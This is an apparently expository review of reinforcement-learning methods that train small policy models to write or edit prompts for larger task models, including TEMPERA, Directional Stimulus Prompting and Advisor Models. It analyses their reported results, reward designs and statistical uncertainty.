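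TEMPERA did less well on tasks that require comparing two sentences. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, TEMPERA scored 45.2%, below both a hand-written prompt (51.7%) and a prompt with a random example (53.4%). On RTE, a similar task with two categories, TEMPERA scored 60.3% and the random example 60.4%. TEMPERA did clearly better than both simple prompts on SNLI, another three-way inference task, where it scored 56.4% and the random example 47.1%.

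### One edited prompt or one for each question

In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the policy that uses the same editing method but ignores the question, so it produces one edited prompt for the whole task.

| Prompt | SST-2 | MR | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 82.8 | 80.9 | 76.9 |
| One edited prompt for the task | 92.0 | 87.4 | 81.3 |
| Edited for each question | 91.9 | 88.2 | 84.3 |

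Editing the prompt for each question made no difference on SST-2, and the gain of 0.8 points on MR is smaller than the variation between runs. On AG News the gain was 3.0 points, about twice the standard deviation in the main results. Per-question editing scored 7.4 points higher than the hand-written prompt on AG News, but the fixed prompt accounts for 4.4 of those points.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that SST-2 is too easy for per-question editing to matter. Editing may also help little there because every film review calls for the same judgment, so one set of examples could suit nearly all of them. News stories vary more, and a report on company profits may be easier to classify when the prompt's examples include other business stories.

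The policy might also do some of the classification itself. If it can identify a sports story from RoBERTa's hidden states, it can choose examples and label words that push the answer towards "Sports". This would be a limited form of answer leakage, even though the policy can't write the answer. The paper doesn't report how often the chosen examples share the question's correct label, which would help show whether this happens.

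Later systems also did better with per-question prompts, though the comparisons were less controlled. Kong, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *QPO*, trained GPT-2 to write a prompt for each question, using recorded results from 150 existing prompts. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the task model and no examples in the prompt, QPO scored 79.0% on AG News, compared with 70.3% for the best fixed prompt. With six examples in the prompt, the gap was smaller, at 85.6% to 83.8%. Examples may provide much of the help that a tailored instruction would otherwise give. However, the fixed prompts came from different methods, so the gap also reflects how well each method finds prompts.

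Kwon and colleagues compared fixed and per-question prompts using the same training method, with Gemma-7B as both the policy and the task model. Per-question prompts raised accuracy from 56.3% to 57.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 72.2% to 78.7% on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions. This policy receives the question and can write freely, so some of the gain may come from working out part of the answer in the prompt. One of its prompts for a machine-learning question mentions the bias-variance trade-off, which is subject knowledge and not just an instruction.

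A good fixed prompt can also beat per-question editing. Kwon and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to write one prompt per task for RoBERTa-large, the task model. Its prompts beat TEMPERA's published scores on four of six datasets, by 0.9 to 3.9 points. Mistral-7B is about 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large, so the result is better evidence for the value of a capable prompt writer than for what small policies can do.

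### Which edits help

Zhang and colleagues compared the types of edit by letting the policy change only the examples, then the label words as well, then all three parts of the prompt.

| Edits allowed | SST-2 | MR | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 91.2 | 87.2 | 82.2 |
| Examples and label words | 91.9 | 88.2 | 84.3 |
| Examples, label words and instruction | 92.4 | 88.4 | 85.5 |

Editing the label words added between 0.7 and 2.1 points, and editing the instruction added between 0.2 and 1.2. The smallest differences mean little, because the full system's SST-2 score itself differs by 0.5 points between this experiment (92.4) and the main results (91.9). The contribution of the example edits is unknown because the experiment doesn't include a score for the unedited prompt.

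The middle row is identical to the per-question scores in the comparison with a fixed prompt, so that comparison apparently left out instruction edits. The fixed prompt did slightly better on SST-2 and MR than editing only the examples for each question. On those datasets, having more kinds of edit mattered at least as much as adapting to the question.

Other changes to the examples had small effects. Doubling the pool from 16 to 32 added at most 0.4 points. Using eight examples in the prompt instead of four helped slightly on the film reviews, but it lowered accuracy on AG News from 84.3% to 82.2% because the longer prompts exceeded RoBERTa's 512-token limit and were cut off.

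### Two figures for data efficiency

The paper gives two figures for how much labelled data TEMPERA saves compared with fine-tuning. The introduction reports similar accuracy with 4 times fewer examples, averaged over SST-2, MR, AG News and RTE. The abstract gives an average of 5.33 times without naming the tasks, and Zhang and colleagues kept this figure in the version published at ICLR 2023. Savings on individual datasets range from about 4 times on Yelp to almost 8 times on SST-2.

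Both figures may overstate TEMPERA's advantage. The pool of 16 examples is separate from the training set, so on a two-category task TEMPERA has 48 labelled examples to draw on, not 32. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa with a learning rate of 0.0003, 30 times the rate Deng and colleagues used for the same model. If that rate was too high, fine-tuning would have needed more data than it would at a lower rate. With 512 training examples per category, fine-tuning was within half a point of TEMPERA on SST-2 and almost a point ahead on AG News.

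Neither figure includes runs of the task model. The example SST-2 command in Zhang and colleagues' released code sets training at 3 million edits, and RoBERTa has to process the new prompt after each one.

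## Directional Stimulus Prompting: keywords and dialogue acts for ChatGPT

TEMPERA's policy takes RoBERTa's hidden states as input, so it cannot work with a model that a company offers only as a text service. In February 2023, Li and colleagues released Directional Stimulus Prompting, which can. Its policy writes a short hint for each input, and training uses nothing from the task model except the text of its replies. This let them work with three models that OpenAI offered only as services: ChatGPT, its predecessor InstructGPT, and Codex, a 175-billion-weight model for writing code.

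The policy is T5, a freely available Google model that turns one text into another. The form of the hint depends on the task. For summarizing a news article, the hint is a list of keywords the summary should include. For a conversation with a booking service, it is a coded statement of what the next reply should do. For an arithmetic problem, it is an opening phrase such as "Let's think step by step", which gets the task model to write out its reasoning.

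### The supervised warm start

RLPrompt had no example prompts for a warm start, but Li and colleagues could extract example hints from data that people had already labelled. For summaries, they run TextRank, a keyword-finding algorithm, on each article and keep only the keywords that also occur in the human-written summary. They then train T5 with supervised learning to generate this list from the article. The dialogue dataset needs no extraction because annotators have already marked the purpose of every reply.

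These hints are only a guess at what would help the task model. Li and colleagues say that the extracted lists contain too many unimportant keywords. Supervised training also rewards T5 equally for reproducing a keyword that would improve ChatGPT's summary and one that would worsen it. The reinforcement learning stage is meant to correct this by scoring hints on the output ChatGPT produces with them.

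### The reinforcement learning stage

This stage trains the warm-started T5 with natural language policy optimization (NLPO), a version of PPO in which the policy can choose each token only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If the candidates had probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, it could pick any of the first three. In RLPrompt, restricting the policy to GPT-2's 20 most likely tokens lowered the scores considerably. The restriction should do less harm here because the probabilities come from a T5 that has already learned to write keywords, so most of the allowed tokens are plausible parts of keywords.

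A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its warm-started version π₀, and its strength β adapts during training. After each update, the trainer measures the divergence KL and compares it with a target:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + K · e)

where K is a constant that controls how fast β can change. For summaries, β starts at 0.005 and the target is 0.5. If the measured divergence is 0.8, then e would be 0.6 but the limit cuts it to 0.2, and with K = 0.1 the penalty's strength rises by 2%. For dialogues, Li and colleagues start β at 0.01 and set a lower target of 0.2, because the hints are in a fixed notation and are useless if the policy drifts out of it.

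For summaries, the full reward for a hint z with keywords k is

r(x, z) = R(x, y) + Σ_k b_k − β · log( π(z | x) / π₀(z | x) )

R measures how closely the task model's summary y matches the human-written one. The keyword reward b_k is +1 if the keyword occurs in the human-written summary and −0.2 if it doesn't. T5 gets this reward as soon as it finishes a keyword, so it learns which keywords were good, whereas R alone would reward them all together based on the final summary.

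The two values determine how selective the policy should be. If a keyword has probability p of being in the human-written summary, adding it changes the expected keyword reward by p − 0.2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one in six. The keyword reward alone therefore favours fairly long lists. During training, the share of T5's keywords that occurred in the human-written summary rose along with the summary scores. Li and colleagues also found that very precise lists didn't necessarily help if they were too short.

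The keyword reward is computed from the labelled data and doesn't depend on ChatGPT. It may also influence training more than the summary score does. In the first version of the paper, which used Codex and a penalty of −0.25, the reward multiplied the summary score by 0.1. Even if that score runs from 0 to 100, one correct keyword raised the reward as much as a ten-point improvement in the summary. The KL penalty is smaller still. At β = 0.005, making a hint ten times as likely lowers the reward by about 0.01.

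### News summaries

The summarization experiments use the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs news articles with human-written summaries. Li and colleagues trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pairs and tested on 500. The scores are ROUGE measures, which count the text that a generated summary shares with the human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. The hints raised ChatGPT's scores by one to two points.

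One of the paper's examples is an article about a man who skied down a heap of dirty snow in Boston.

| Prompt | Keywords from T5 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | | 37.6 |
| Warm start only | Vlad Tarasov; 65 inches; Boston; Seaport District; the city; $30 an hour; volunteers | 46.9 |
| Warm start and reinforcement learning | Vlad Tarasov; ski; Boston; large snow farm; Seaport District; surreal; video; filthy; snowfall | 71.3 |

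The warm-started policy picked out details about the snowfall and the volunteers who cleared it, so ChatGPT wrote a sentence about them that the human-written summary doesn't have. After reinforcement learning, seven of the nine keywords occur word for word in the human-written summary, compared with four of seven before, which raises the keyword reward from 3.4 to 6.6. ROUGE-1 rises by 34 points, far more than the average gain, partly because the human-written summary copies whole sentences from the article and words like "surreal" and "filthy" led ChatGPT to the same sentences.

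The first version of the paper reports the effects of the two training stages separately, using Codex as the task model. The warm start alone improved scores only slightly, and more training data did not clearly increase that improvement. Reinforcement learning then improved scores substantially, and the gain grew with the amount of data. With 2,000 training pairs, the complete method raised the average ROUGE score by a relative 7.2%.

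A summary might score well on ROUGE because it shares words with the human-written one, even if it doesn't share its content. Li and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 which of two ChatGPT summaries better matched the key points of the human-written one. GPT-4 preferred the summary written with hints for 255 articles and the one written without them for 222, and rated the two equal for 23. If the two kinds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time, so the result is compatible with a small improvement in content but doesn't establish one.

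### Keywords without reinforcement learning

Because the keyword reward depends only on labelled data, supervised training can also teach a model to predict the right keywords. *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization* (Xu, Karim and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called SigExt. The researchers split each article into phrases, label each phrase by whether it closely matches one in the human-written summary, and train a 433-million-parameter model to predict the labels. The highest-scoring phrases go into the task model's prompt.

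They compared SigExt with Directional Stimulus Prompting on CNN/Daily Mail, with ChatGPT as the task model and 4,000 training examples for each method.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no hint | 38.5 | 25.5 |
| Directional Stimulus Prompting | 40.2 | 26.8 |
| SigExt | 42.2 | 27.0 |

SigExt's ROUGE-1 gain was about twice as large, although the two methods were almost level on ROUGE-L. This suggests that in the Codex experiment, reinforcement learning improved on a warm start that may have been weak because of how it was set up. T5 had to reproduce a noisy list in order, whereas SigExt evaluates each phrase separately. The settings for T5 also cut its input off after 512 tokens, while SigExt reads up to 4,000. None of these advantages requires feedback from the task model during training, though Xu and colleagues used such feedback to choose how many phrases to include,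 by comparing ROUGE scores on a validation set.

Their other results help show what the keywords contribute. With Claude Instant, an Anthropic model, the ROUGE-1 score on CNN/Daily Mail was 38.1 without hints, 40.2 with an extractor trained on seven other datasets, and 42.0 with one trained on CNN/Daily Mail. About half of the gain therefore came from learning what people generally put in summaries, and the rest from learning what CNN/Daily Mail's writers put in theirs. On scientific papers, where the task is to write the abstract, trained keywords added only 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that abstracts have such a standard format that the model can already predict what belongs in them. On transcripts of council meetings, whose summaries are harder to predict, the gain was 10.1 points.

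Human annotators also checked Claude Instant's summaries of 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles against a list of facts that a summary should include. The summaries covered 43.8% of the facts without hints and 52.4% with them.

But a summary that matches the human-written one more closely isn't always more accurate. When Xu and colleagues added phrases that occur in the human-written summary but not in the article, Claude Instant's ROUGE-1 score rose from 42.0 to 50.0, while an automatic measure of factual consistency with the article fell from 82.3 to 78.8. Phrases from the source text can also cause errors. In one conversation, a customer asks to pay £180 for a pair of earphones and the seller refuses. When the keyphrases included "£180", the open model Mistral-7B wrote that the seller had offered that price. Rewarding a policy for ROUGE and keyword matches does little to discourage such errors.

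### Booking dialogues

Directional Stimulus Prompting had its largest gains on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which people ask an assistant for restaurants, hotels, trains and other services. The task model writes the assistant's next reply, with placeholders such as "[value_name]" that software later fills in from a database.

T5's hint is a dialogue act, a short code for the purpose of the reply. For example, "[restaurant] [inform] choice [request] food" means the assistant should give the number of matching restaurants and ask what kind of food the customer wants. ChatGPT's prompt defines the codes and includes three example conversations with an act beside each of the assistant's replies. The plain prompt has three example conversations without acts.

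Four scores measure the results on 1,000 test conversations. Inform is the percentage of conversations in which the assistant offers something that meets the customer's requirements, and Success is the percentage in which it answers every request for details. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches the original replies. The combined score is the average of Inform and Success, plus BLEU.

| Prompt for ChatGPT | Training dialogues | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
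|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0 | 71.8 | 44.1 | 10.5 | 68.4 |
| Warm start only | 80 | 76.6 | 66.5 | 11.2 | 82.8 |
| Warm start and reinforcement learning | 80 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 10.2 | 96.7 |
| Warm start only | 800 | 72.7 | 64.7 | 11.8 | 80.5 |
| Warm start and reinforcement learning | 800 | 95.3 | 82.3 | 10.9 | 99.6 |

With 80 training dialogues, the combined score rose by 28.3 points, the 41.4% relative gain that Li and colleagues report in their abstract. The warm start added 14.4 points and reinforcement learning 13.9. The warm start mainly raised Success, by 22.4 points, while Inform gained more from reinforcement learning (14.3 points) than from the warm start (4.8). Sampling error can't explain gains of this size, since the 15.7-point rise in Success from reinforcement learning has a standard error of only about 2 points. Codex showed a similar pattern, with its combined score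 rising from 66.8 to 81.7 after the warm start and to 93.3 after reinforcement learning.

Ten times as much data made the warm-started policy slightly worse for ChatGPT and the fully trained one slightly better. Training on 80 dialogues gave most of the benefit, which suggests that the policy was learning a small set of patterns.

Systems that learn to write the replies themselves need more data to reach the same level. With 80 dialogues, three of them had combined scores of 29.9, 57.4 and 76.4. GALAXY, the strongest system in the comparison, scored 100.2 with about 800 dialogues and 110.4 with all 8,438. ChatGPT with hints learned from 800 dialogues scored 10.8 points below GALAXY's best result, and BLEU accounted for 9.6 of those points. It matched that version of GALAXY on Inform and was three points behind on Success. Li and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's low BLEU scores to the different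 style of its replies.

That doesn't explain why BLEU fell during reinforcement learning. Inform and Success apply only to whole conversations, and the policy trains on one reply at a time, so its reward was the BLEU score of each reply. Yet the overall BLEU score fell with both task models and both amounts of data, while Inform and Success, which were not part of the reward, rose. One possible reason is that BLEU averaged over single replies is calculated differently from BLEU over the whole test set, so a policy can improve one at the expense of the other. Another is that the policy learned to request more details in each reply, since BLEU penalises unnecessary information and Inform and Success don't.

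### What a dialogue act tells ChatGPT

In one test conversation, a customer wants a moderately priced restaurant in the centre of town, and the database has several matches. Without a hint, ChatGPT names one and offers to book a table. This is a reasonable reply, but the human assistant in the dataset gave the number of matches and asked about the type of food. After reinforcement learning, T5 produces the same dialogue act that annotators assigned to the human's reply, and with this hint ChatGPT asks, "do you have a specific cuisine in mind?"

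ChatGPT could already ask that question. The hint supplied a convention of this booking service, which asks about food before it recommends a restaurant. ChatGPT could not have inferred that convention from general knowledge, and could infer it only partly from three example conversations. The same applies to the news summaries, where several choices of content would be reasonable but the score depends on matching one author's choice.

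The small model, T5, therefore does a large part of the task, since it decides what the assistant will say and ChatGPT puts it into words. This is close to answer leakage, because the dialogue act is a shorthand version of the reply, but the method is meant to divide the work this way. Because of this division, the rise from 68.4 to 96.7 is poor evidence that ChatGPT already had an unused ability to book restaurants.

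The plain prompt is also a weak baseline, because it lacks the definitions of the dialogue acts and the labels on the example replies. A written guide to how the service usually replies, including when it asks another question and which details it gives, might have produced some of the gain without any training. This problem doesn't affect the 13.9 points gained from reinforcement learning, since ChatGPT got the same instructions and examples before and after that stage.

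### The same recipe for negotiation and tutoring

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar two-stage method to conversations in which the assistant has its own goal. Its policy, PPDPP, is a RoBERTa-large model that chooses a strategy before each of ChatGPT's turns. The list has 5 to 11 strategies, depending on the task, and a fixed table converts the choice into a written instruction.

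The warm start uses human conversations with labelled strategies. For reinforcement learning, one copy of ChatGPT plays the assistant, another plays the seller, patient or student, and a third judges whether the assistant has achieved its goal. The judge gives ten verdicts, whose average determines the reward, and each turn that leaves the conversation unfinished lowers the reward by 0.1. Unlike T5's reward, which depended on a single reply, this one depends on the entire conversation.

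The experiments include runs with each stage left out. In the negotiation task, the assistant is the buyer, and its score is the share it wins of the gap between the two sides' target prices, or zero if there is no deal. The other scores are percentages of conversations that reach their goal.

| Training | Negotiation | Emotional support | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ChatGPT alone) | 15.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
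| Warm start only | 22.8 | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 33.5 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Both | 33.8 | 84.6 | 84.1 |

The warm start was almost unnecessary here. Adding it to reinforcement learning changed the outcome of a net one in 130 emotional support conversations and two in 113 tutoring conversations. It probably matters less here because the policy picks from eight strategies instead of writing text. An untrained policy will soon try the good strategies, but an untrained T5 could write random tokens for a very long time before it produced a valid dialogue act.

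In the negotiations, reinforcement learning raised the buyer's share of the price gap from 22.8% to 33.8% but lowered the proportion of negotiations that ended in a deal from 66.5% to 61.2%. The reward favoured better prices, and a buyer who holds out for them loses some sellers. ChatGPT played the other party and acted as judge in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may be specific to how ChatGPT behaves in those roles.

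### Trigger phrases for arithmetic

In their third experiment, Li and colleagues trained T5 to write a phrase that starts InstructGPT's reasoning on a mathematics problem. T5 learned existing phrases during the warm start, then found new ones through reinforcement learning, such as "Let's think step by step using our creative brains" and "Let's think like a detective step by step. First,". T5 receives the problem as input, but the published examples of its phrases contain no facts, methods or partial answers, so if they help, the improvement has to come from InstructGPT's own ability to reason.

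Li and colleagues tested the policy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. They compared its phrases with 14 trigger phrases written by people and one found by an automatic search. On MultiArith, InstructGPT answered 210 of 250 questions correctly (84.0%) with the policy's phrases and 204 (81.6%) with the best fixed phrase. On AQuA, it answered 98 of 254 correctly (38.6%) with the policy's phrases and 97 (38.2%) with the best fixed phrase.

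The standard error of a percentage correct is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. For MultiArith, this gives 2.3 points for the policy and 2.5 points for the fixed phrase. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 3.4 points. A 95% confidence interval for the policy's lead runs from about −4 to +9 points. On AQuA, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points, ten times the lead.

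Both phrases were tested on the same questions, which can make the comparison more precise if they mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. But even if their outcomes had differed on only eight MultiArith questions, with the policy's phrase leading to the right answer on seven and the other phrase on one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 7% of the time. InstructGPT also sampled its answers at random, so its replies vary from one run to the next.

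The comparison puts the policy at a disadvantage by using test scores to pick the best of 15 fixed phrases on each dataset, which favours phrases that scored well by chance. A user who had to choose one phrase in advance could expect to do somewhat worse. The policy did score higher than both the human-written phrases and the automatically found one, as the abstract states, but the margins are too small to show that choosing a phrase for each question is better than reusing a good one. MultiArith would have needed about 1,900 test questions to distinguish a lead of 2.4 points from sampling error at the usual 95% level.

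## Advisor Models: free-form advice for frontier models

In Directional Stimulus Prompting, every hint has a set form, such as a list of keywords or a dialogue act. Advisor Models, which Asawa and colleagues released in October 2025 and later revised for ICML 2026, drops that restriction. Its prompt policy, the advisor, is a small open model, in most experiments Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The advisor reads each input and writes advice to the task model in ordinary sentences. Asawa and colleagues train it with GRPO on rewards computed from the task model's output and give it no example hints.

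The advisor doesn't need a supervised warm start because Qwen already follows instructions. It writes readable advice from the first training step, whereas RLPrompt's policy started out writing gibberish. The instruction that developers write for the advisor also partly substitutes for a warm start. In an experiment on review length, Asawa and colleagues instructed the advisor to think carefully about length, and the average reward reached 0.96 out of 1 after five passes through the training data. When they asked only for advice in general, the reward was 0.75 after five passes and took 25 more to reach the same level.

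### Three ways to give advice

In the two-step form, the advisor reads the input and writes its advice, and the task model answers with both in its prompt.

In the three-step form, the task model first attempts an answer, the advisor reads the input and the attempt and writes advice, and the task model then revises its answer. Finding a fault in an existing answer should be easier than giving useful advice without one, and Asawa and colleagues found that the advisor learned better with this form on tax problems. After training, this form doubles the number of calls to the task model. During training, the first attempts can come from a single run over the data, because the task model never changes.

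The multi-turn form is for agents, which take many actions to complete a task. The advisor writes advice, the agent takes five actions, and the advisor reads what happened before advising again. Longer gaps between rounds of advice make training faster but give the advisor less influence. Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the agent decide when to ask for help. Frontier models rarely asked, and training could not encourage them to ask more often because it changes only the advisor.

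### Matryoshka Pilot, an earlier controller

A year earlier, in *Matryoshka Pilot*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had trained Llama-3-8B to guide commercial models through multi-step tasks. Their controller breaks a mathematics problem into smaller ones, writes a plan for an agent, or summarises a user's history. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

Its training differs from that of Advisor Models in two ways. It usually begins with a supervised warm start, on guidance that a more capable model such as GPT-3.5 has written. It then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs. The trainer samples several pieces of guidance for the same input, runs the task model with each, and pairs one that led to success, g⁺, with one that led to failure, g⁻. The loss for a pair is

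L = −log σ( (1/η) · [ log( π(g⁺) / π_old(g⁺) ) − log( π(g⁻) / π_old(g⁻) ) ] )

where π_old is the controller from the previous round, η is a constant, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the controller becomes more likely to write g⁺, and less likely to write g⁻, than it was a round earlier. DPO uses only which of the two did better, while GRPO also uses the size of the rewards. An input whose samples all succeed or all fail gives no pair, so it is as useless here as a unanimous group is in GRPO.

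On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, training raised the success rate of GPT-3.5 from 81% to 96% of 134 tasks. According to the breakdown in the 2024 version, 16 of the 19 additional tasks solved were of a single type, in which the agent has to find an object and examine it under a lamp. With plans from the untrained controller, GPT-3.5 had solved only 2 of the 18 tasks of this type, while an earlier planning method with no controller had solved 12. So training helped partly by stopping the controller from giving bad plans.

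Training helped much less with arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1% with GPT-3.5 and from 95.4% to 95.6% with GPT-4o mini.

### Learning what a user wants

Asawa and colleagues had their clearest successes on tasks where the task model lacks a fact about the user. In the review-length experiment, GPT-4o mini writes reviews of books, films and television programmes for named people, each of whom prefers a length between 10 and 1,000 words. No prompt mentions these preferences, so the advisor can discover them only through the reward:

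R = 1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length)

Before training, the advisor makes the preferences up. One user, Matei, wants ten words, and the untrained advisor recommends 500 to 600 words on the themes of *Frankenstein*. If four samples for Matei led to reviews of the following lengths, GRPO would score them like this:

| Length of review | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
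| 550 words | 0.02 | −0.90 |
| 300 words | 0.03 | −0.73 |
| 100 words | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 40 words | 0.25 | +1.63 |

None of the four is close to ten words, but the update still favours the shortest. After training, the advisor generates instructions for GPT-4o mini to write a review of about 8 to 10 words for Matei and one of 1,000 words for Alex, who wants that length.

Two more experiments used the same models. In one, users want reviews at five reading levels, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each review fits. In the other, students want worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each student likes or dislikes being asked questions, and likes or dislikes seeing several methods. The reward is 1 if the solution meets both preferences, 0.4 if it meets one and 0 if it meets neither. The baseline is GEPA, which searches for a single fixed prompt and had equal access to the reward. The table gives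 the results from the first version of the paper.

| Hidden preference | Training and test items | GEPA | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review length (reward) | 450 and 50 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Reading level (accuracy) | 450 and 50 | 58% | 100% |
| Style of solution (reward) | 400 and 100 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

GEPA's prompts did no better than the unoptimised ones. For the solutions, any prompt that treats all students alike should have this result. If the four combinations of preferences are equally common, any one style suits a quarter of the students completely and half of them partly, so its average score is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45.

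The review-length result is weaker evidence about the limits of fixed prompts, because GEPA missed an easy improvement. Under the formula, a review that is too short never earns less than 0.5, however long the user wanted it to be, so an instruction to write ten words for everybody would have beaten GEPA's 0.47. An even better fixed prompt would have listed each user's name and preferred length.

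Asawa and colleagues later tested such a list with 100 users, using ten training reviews per user and 500 test reviews in total. GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with every preference written into its prompt, and 0.85 with the trained advisor. They conclude that it is hard to convey so many preferences in one prompt. A few lines of ordinary software could also look up a name in a list and pass on a number. The advisor's main contribution is learning the numbers from rewards when nobody has written them down.

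### Tax returns

In RuleArena's tax problems, the model gets a person's circumstances and the full filing instructions, and must calculate the amount owed or refunded. The reward is 1 for the exact amount and 0 for anything else. Asawa and colleagues trained the advisor on 75 problems, going through them 40 times, and tested it on 25. The advisor is Qwen3-8B, the task model is GPT-4.1 mini, and the advice takes the three-step form.

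| Setup | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini alone | 64.8% |
| With the untrained advisor | 52.0% |
| With the trained advisor | 76.8% |

One run through 25 problems can only give a multiple of 4%, so these percentages must be averages over repeated runs. Five runs, the smallest number that fits, would give 125 answers for each setup, of which 81 would be correct for GPT-4.1 mini alone, 65 with the untrained advisor and 96 with the trained one.

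Repeating the test reduces the noise from GPT-4.1 mini's random sampling, but there are still only 25 different tax returns. The standard error of the 12-point gain would be about 13 points if GPT-4.1 mini did equally well or badly on a given return in all five runs, and about 6 points if the 125 answers were independent. Both figures treat the setups as independent, although they were tested on the same returns. The gain over GPT-4.1 mini alone is plausible but uncertain, while the 24.8-point difference between the trained and untrained advisors is more certain.

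### The harm from untrained advice

Untrained advice lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, a net loss of 16 correct answers out of 125. Asawa and colleagues had chosen the three-step form partly as a safeguard, reasoning that the task model would already have its own answer to fall back on. But the advice evidently led GPT-4.1 mini to abandon correct answers more often than it helped correct wrong ones. Training the advisor then gained 31 correct answers, about half of which made up for the initial loss.

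The second try that the three-step form gives GPT-4.1 mini does not by itself explain the final score. The model had the same second try with the untrained advisor and did worse.

Untrained advice isn't always harmful. In a translation experiment, untrained advice from Llama 3.1 8B barely changed GPT-4o mini's score, which was 33.2 alone and 32.6 with the advice. Untrained advice may do more harm on tax problems because one wrong suggestion about a deduction changes the final amount, and the reward gives no credit for a close answer.

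A later system, *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026), trains its advisor to add nothing to the prompt when advice would not help. It runs the frozen model on each training input under several strategies, one of which is to add nothing. If no other strategy does better, the training label is to add nothing. A stronger model that can see the results then writes the advice that would have helped, and a small advisor learns by supervised training to produce it from the input alone. An advisor with 8 billion weights raised a commercial research agent's score on a set of financial questions from 52.9% to 56.6%. The method replaces reinforcement learning with a fixed round of trials, but it requires deciding in advance which strategies to try.

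### Who solves the problem

In the first version of the paper, Asawa and colleagues examined the advice their trained advisors wrote for reasoning tasks. For tax and mathematics problems, the advisor often worked out the entire solution, and the task model repeated it or changed it slightly. For translation, the advisor offered several complete translations to choose from. Asawa and colleagues called this "over-advising", and it is a clear case of answer leakage. The trained advice for Matei's review of *Frankenstein* also includes a full answer, since it ends with a complete eleven-word review as an example.

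Asawa and colleagues don't regard this as a failure. A small model trained on one task can outperform a general model on it, and passing its answers to the general model is one way to use them. But this affects how to interpret the scores, because a rise from 64.8% to 76.8% may come from Qwen3-8B learning to do taxes rather than learning to explain them to GPT-4.1 mini.

### Translating Kalamang

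Kalamang is a language with very few speakers, and it barely appears in the text that language models learn from. In a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, models translate it into English, given words and phrases from a single book. The reward is chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences it shares with the reference. Trained on 200 passages and tested on 50, a Qwen2.5-7B advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8. The trained Llama advisor raised it to 42.5, so the method doesn't depend on Qwen.

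The advisor gets the same excerpts from the book as the task model, but it also goes through the training passages 20 times and gets a reward for each attempt, so it can learn Kalamang vocabulary and translation habits that GPT-4o mini has never encountered. As with the hidden preferences, the new information has to come from the advisor.

The results with other task models suggest how much of the translating the advisor does. Asawa and colleagues gave the advisor trained with GPT-4o mini to two other models without further training:

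| Task model | chrF alone | chrF with the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| A stronger model in the GPT-5 series | 46.2 | 47.8 |

The three models are 13 points apart without advice and within 3 points of one another with it. If the advisor had mainly helped each model use its own abilities, the stronger ones should have kept more of their lead. We would expect the scores to converge if all three models choose from the same translations. This also explains why the strongest model gained only 1.6 points, as it could already translate about as well as the advisor.

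### Fewer steps for a coding agent

The multi-turn experiment uses software issues from Tenacity, a Python library for retrying failed operations. The agent reads code, runs commands and edits files, with at most 40 steps for each issue. Asawa and colleagues removed every training issue that Gemini 2.5 Flash, the task model, could not resolve in five attempts without advice, which left 56. The reward is

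R = 0 if the issue is unresolved, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (40 − steps) / 40 if it is resolved

A fix after 19 steps earns 0.76 and a fix after 14 steps earns 0.83. The reward therefore gives correctness priority, but not absolute priority. An advisor that cut the average from 19 steps to 14 could lose about one in thirteen fixes before its total reward fell.

Training the advisor reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 14.4. In a published example, about an issue with a property called "statistics", the untrained advisor wrote a long plan with guesses at the cause and sample code. The trained advisor told the agent to look at that property first and gave a one-line command to search for it. Because the advisor would get feedback after five actions, it didn't need to plan the whole repair. But every issue comes from the Tenacity library, so the advisor may also have learned where things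 are in that library's code, which wouldn't help in another project.

A run can contain several pieces of advice, but it ends in one reward, and GRPO gives each piece the same advantage. If the agent fails because of one bad suggestion, training discourages the good ones too. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having another model review each imperfect run and propose corrections to particular pieces of advice. Some corrections are sensible but wouldn't change the outcome. For example, if the task model always searches for flights correctly and fails only when it guesses a passenger's identification number, better advice about searching won't help.

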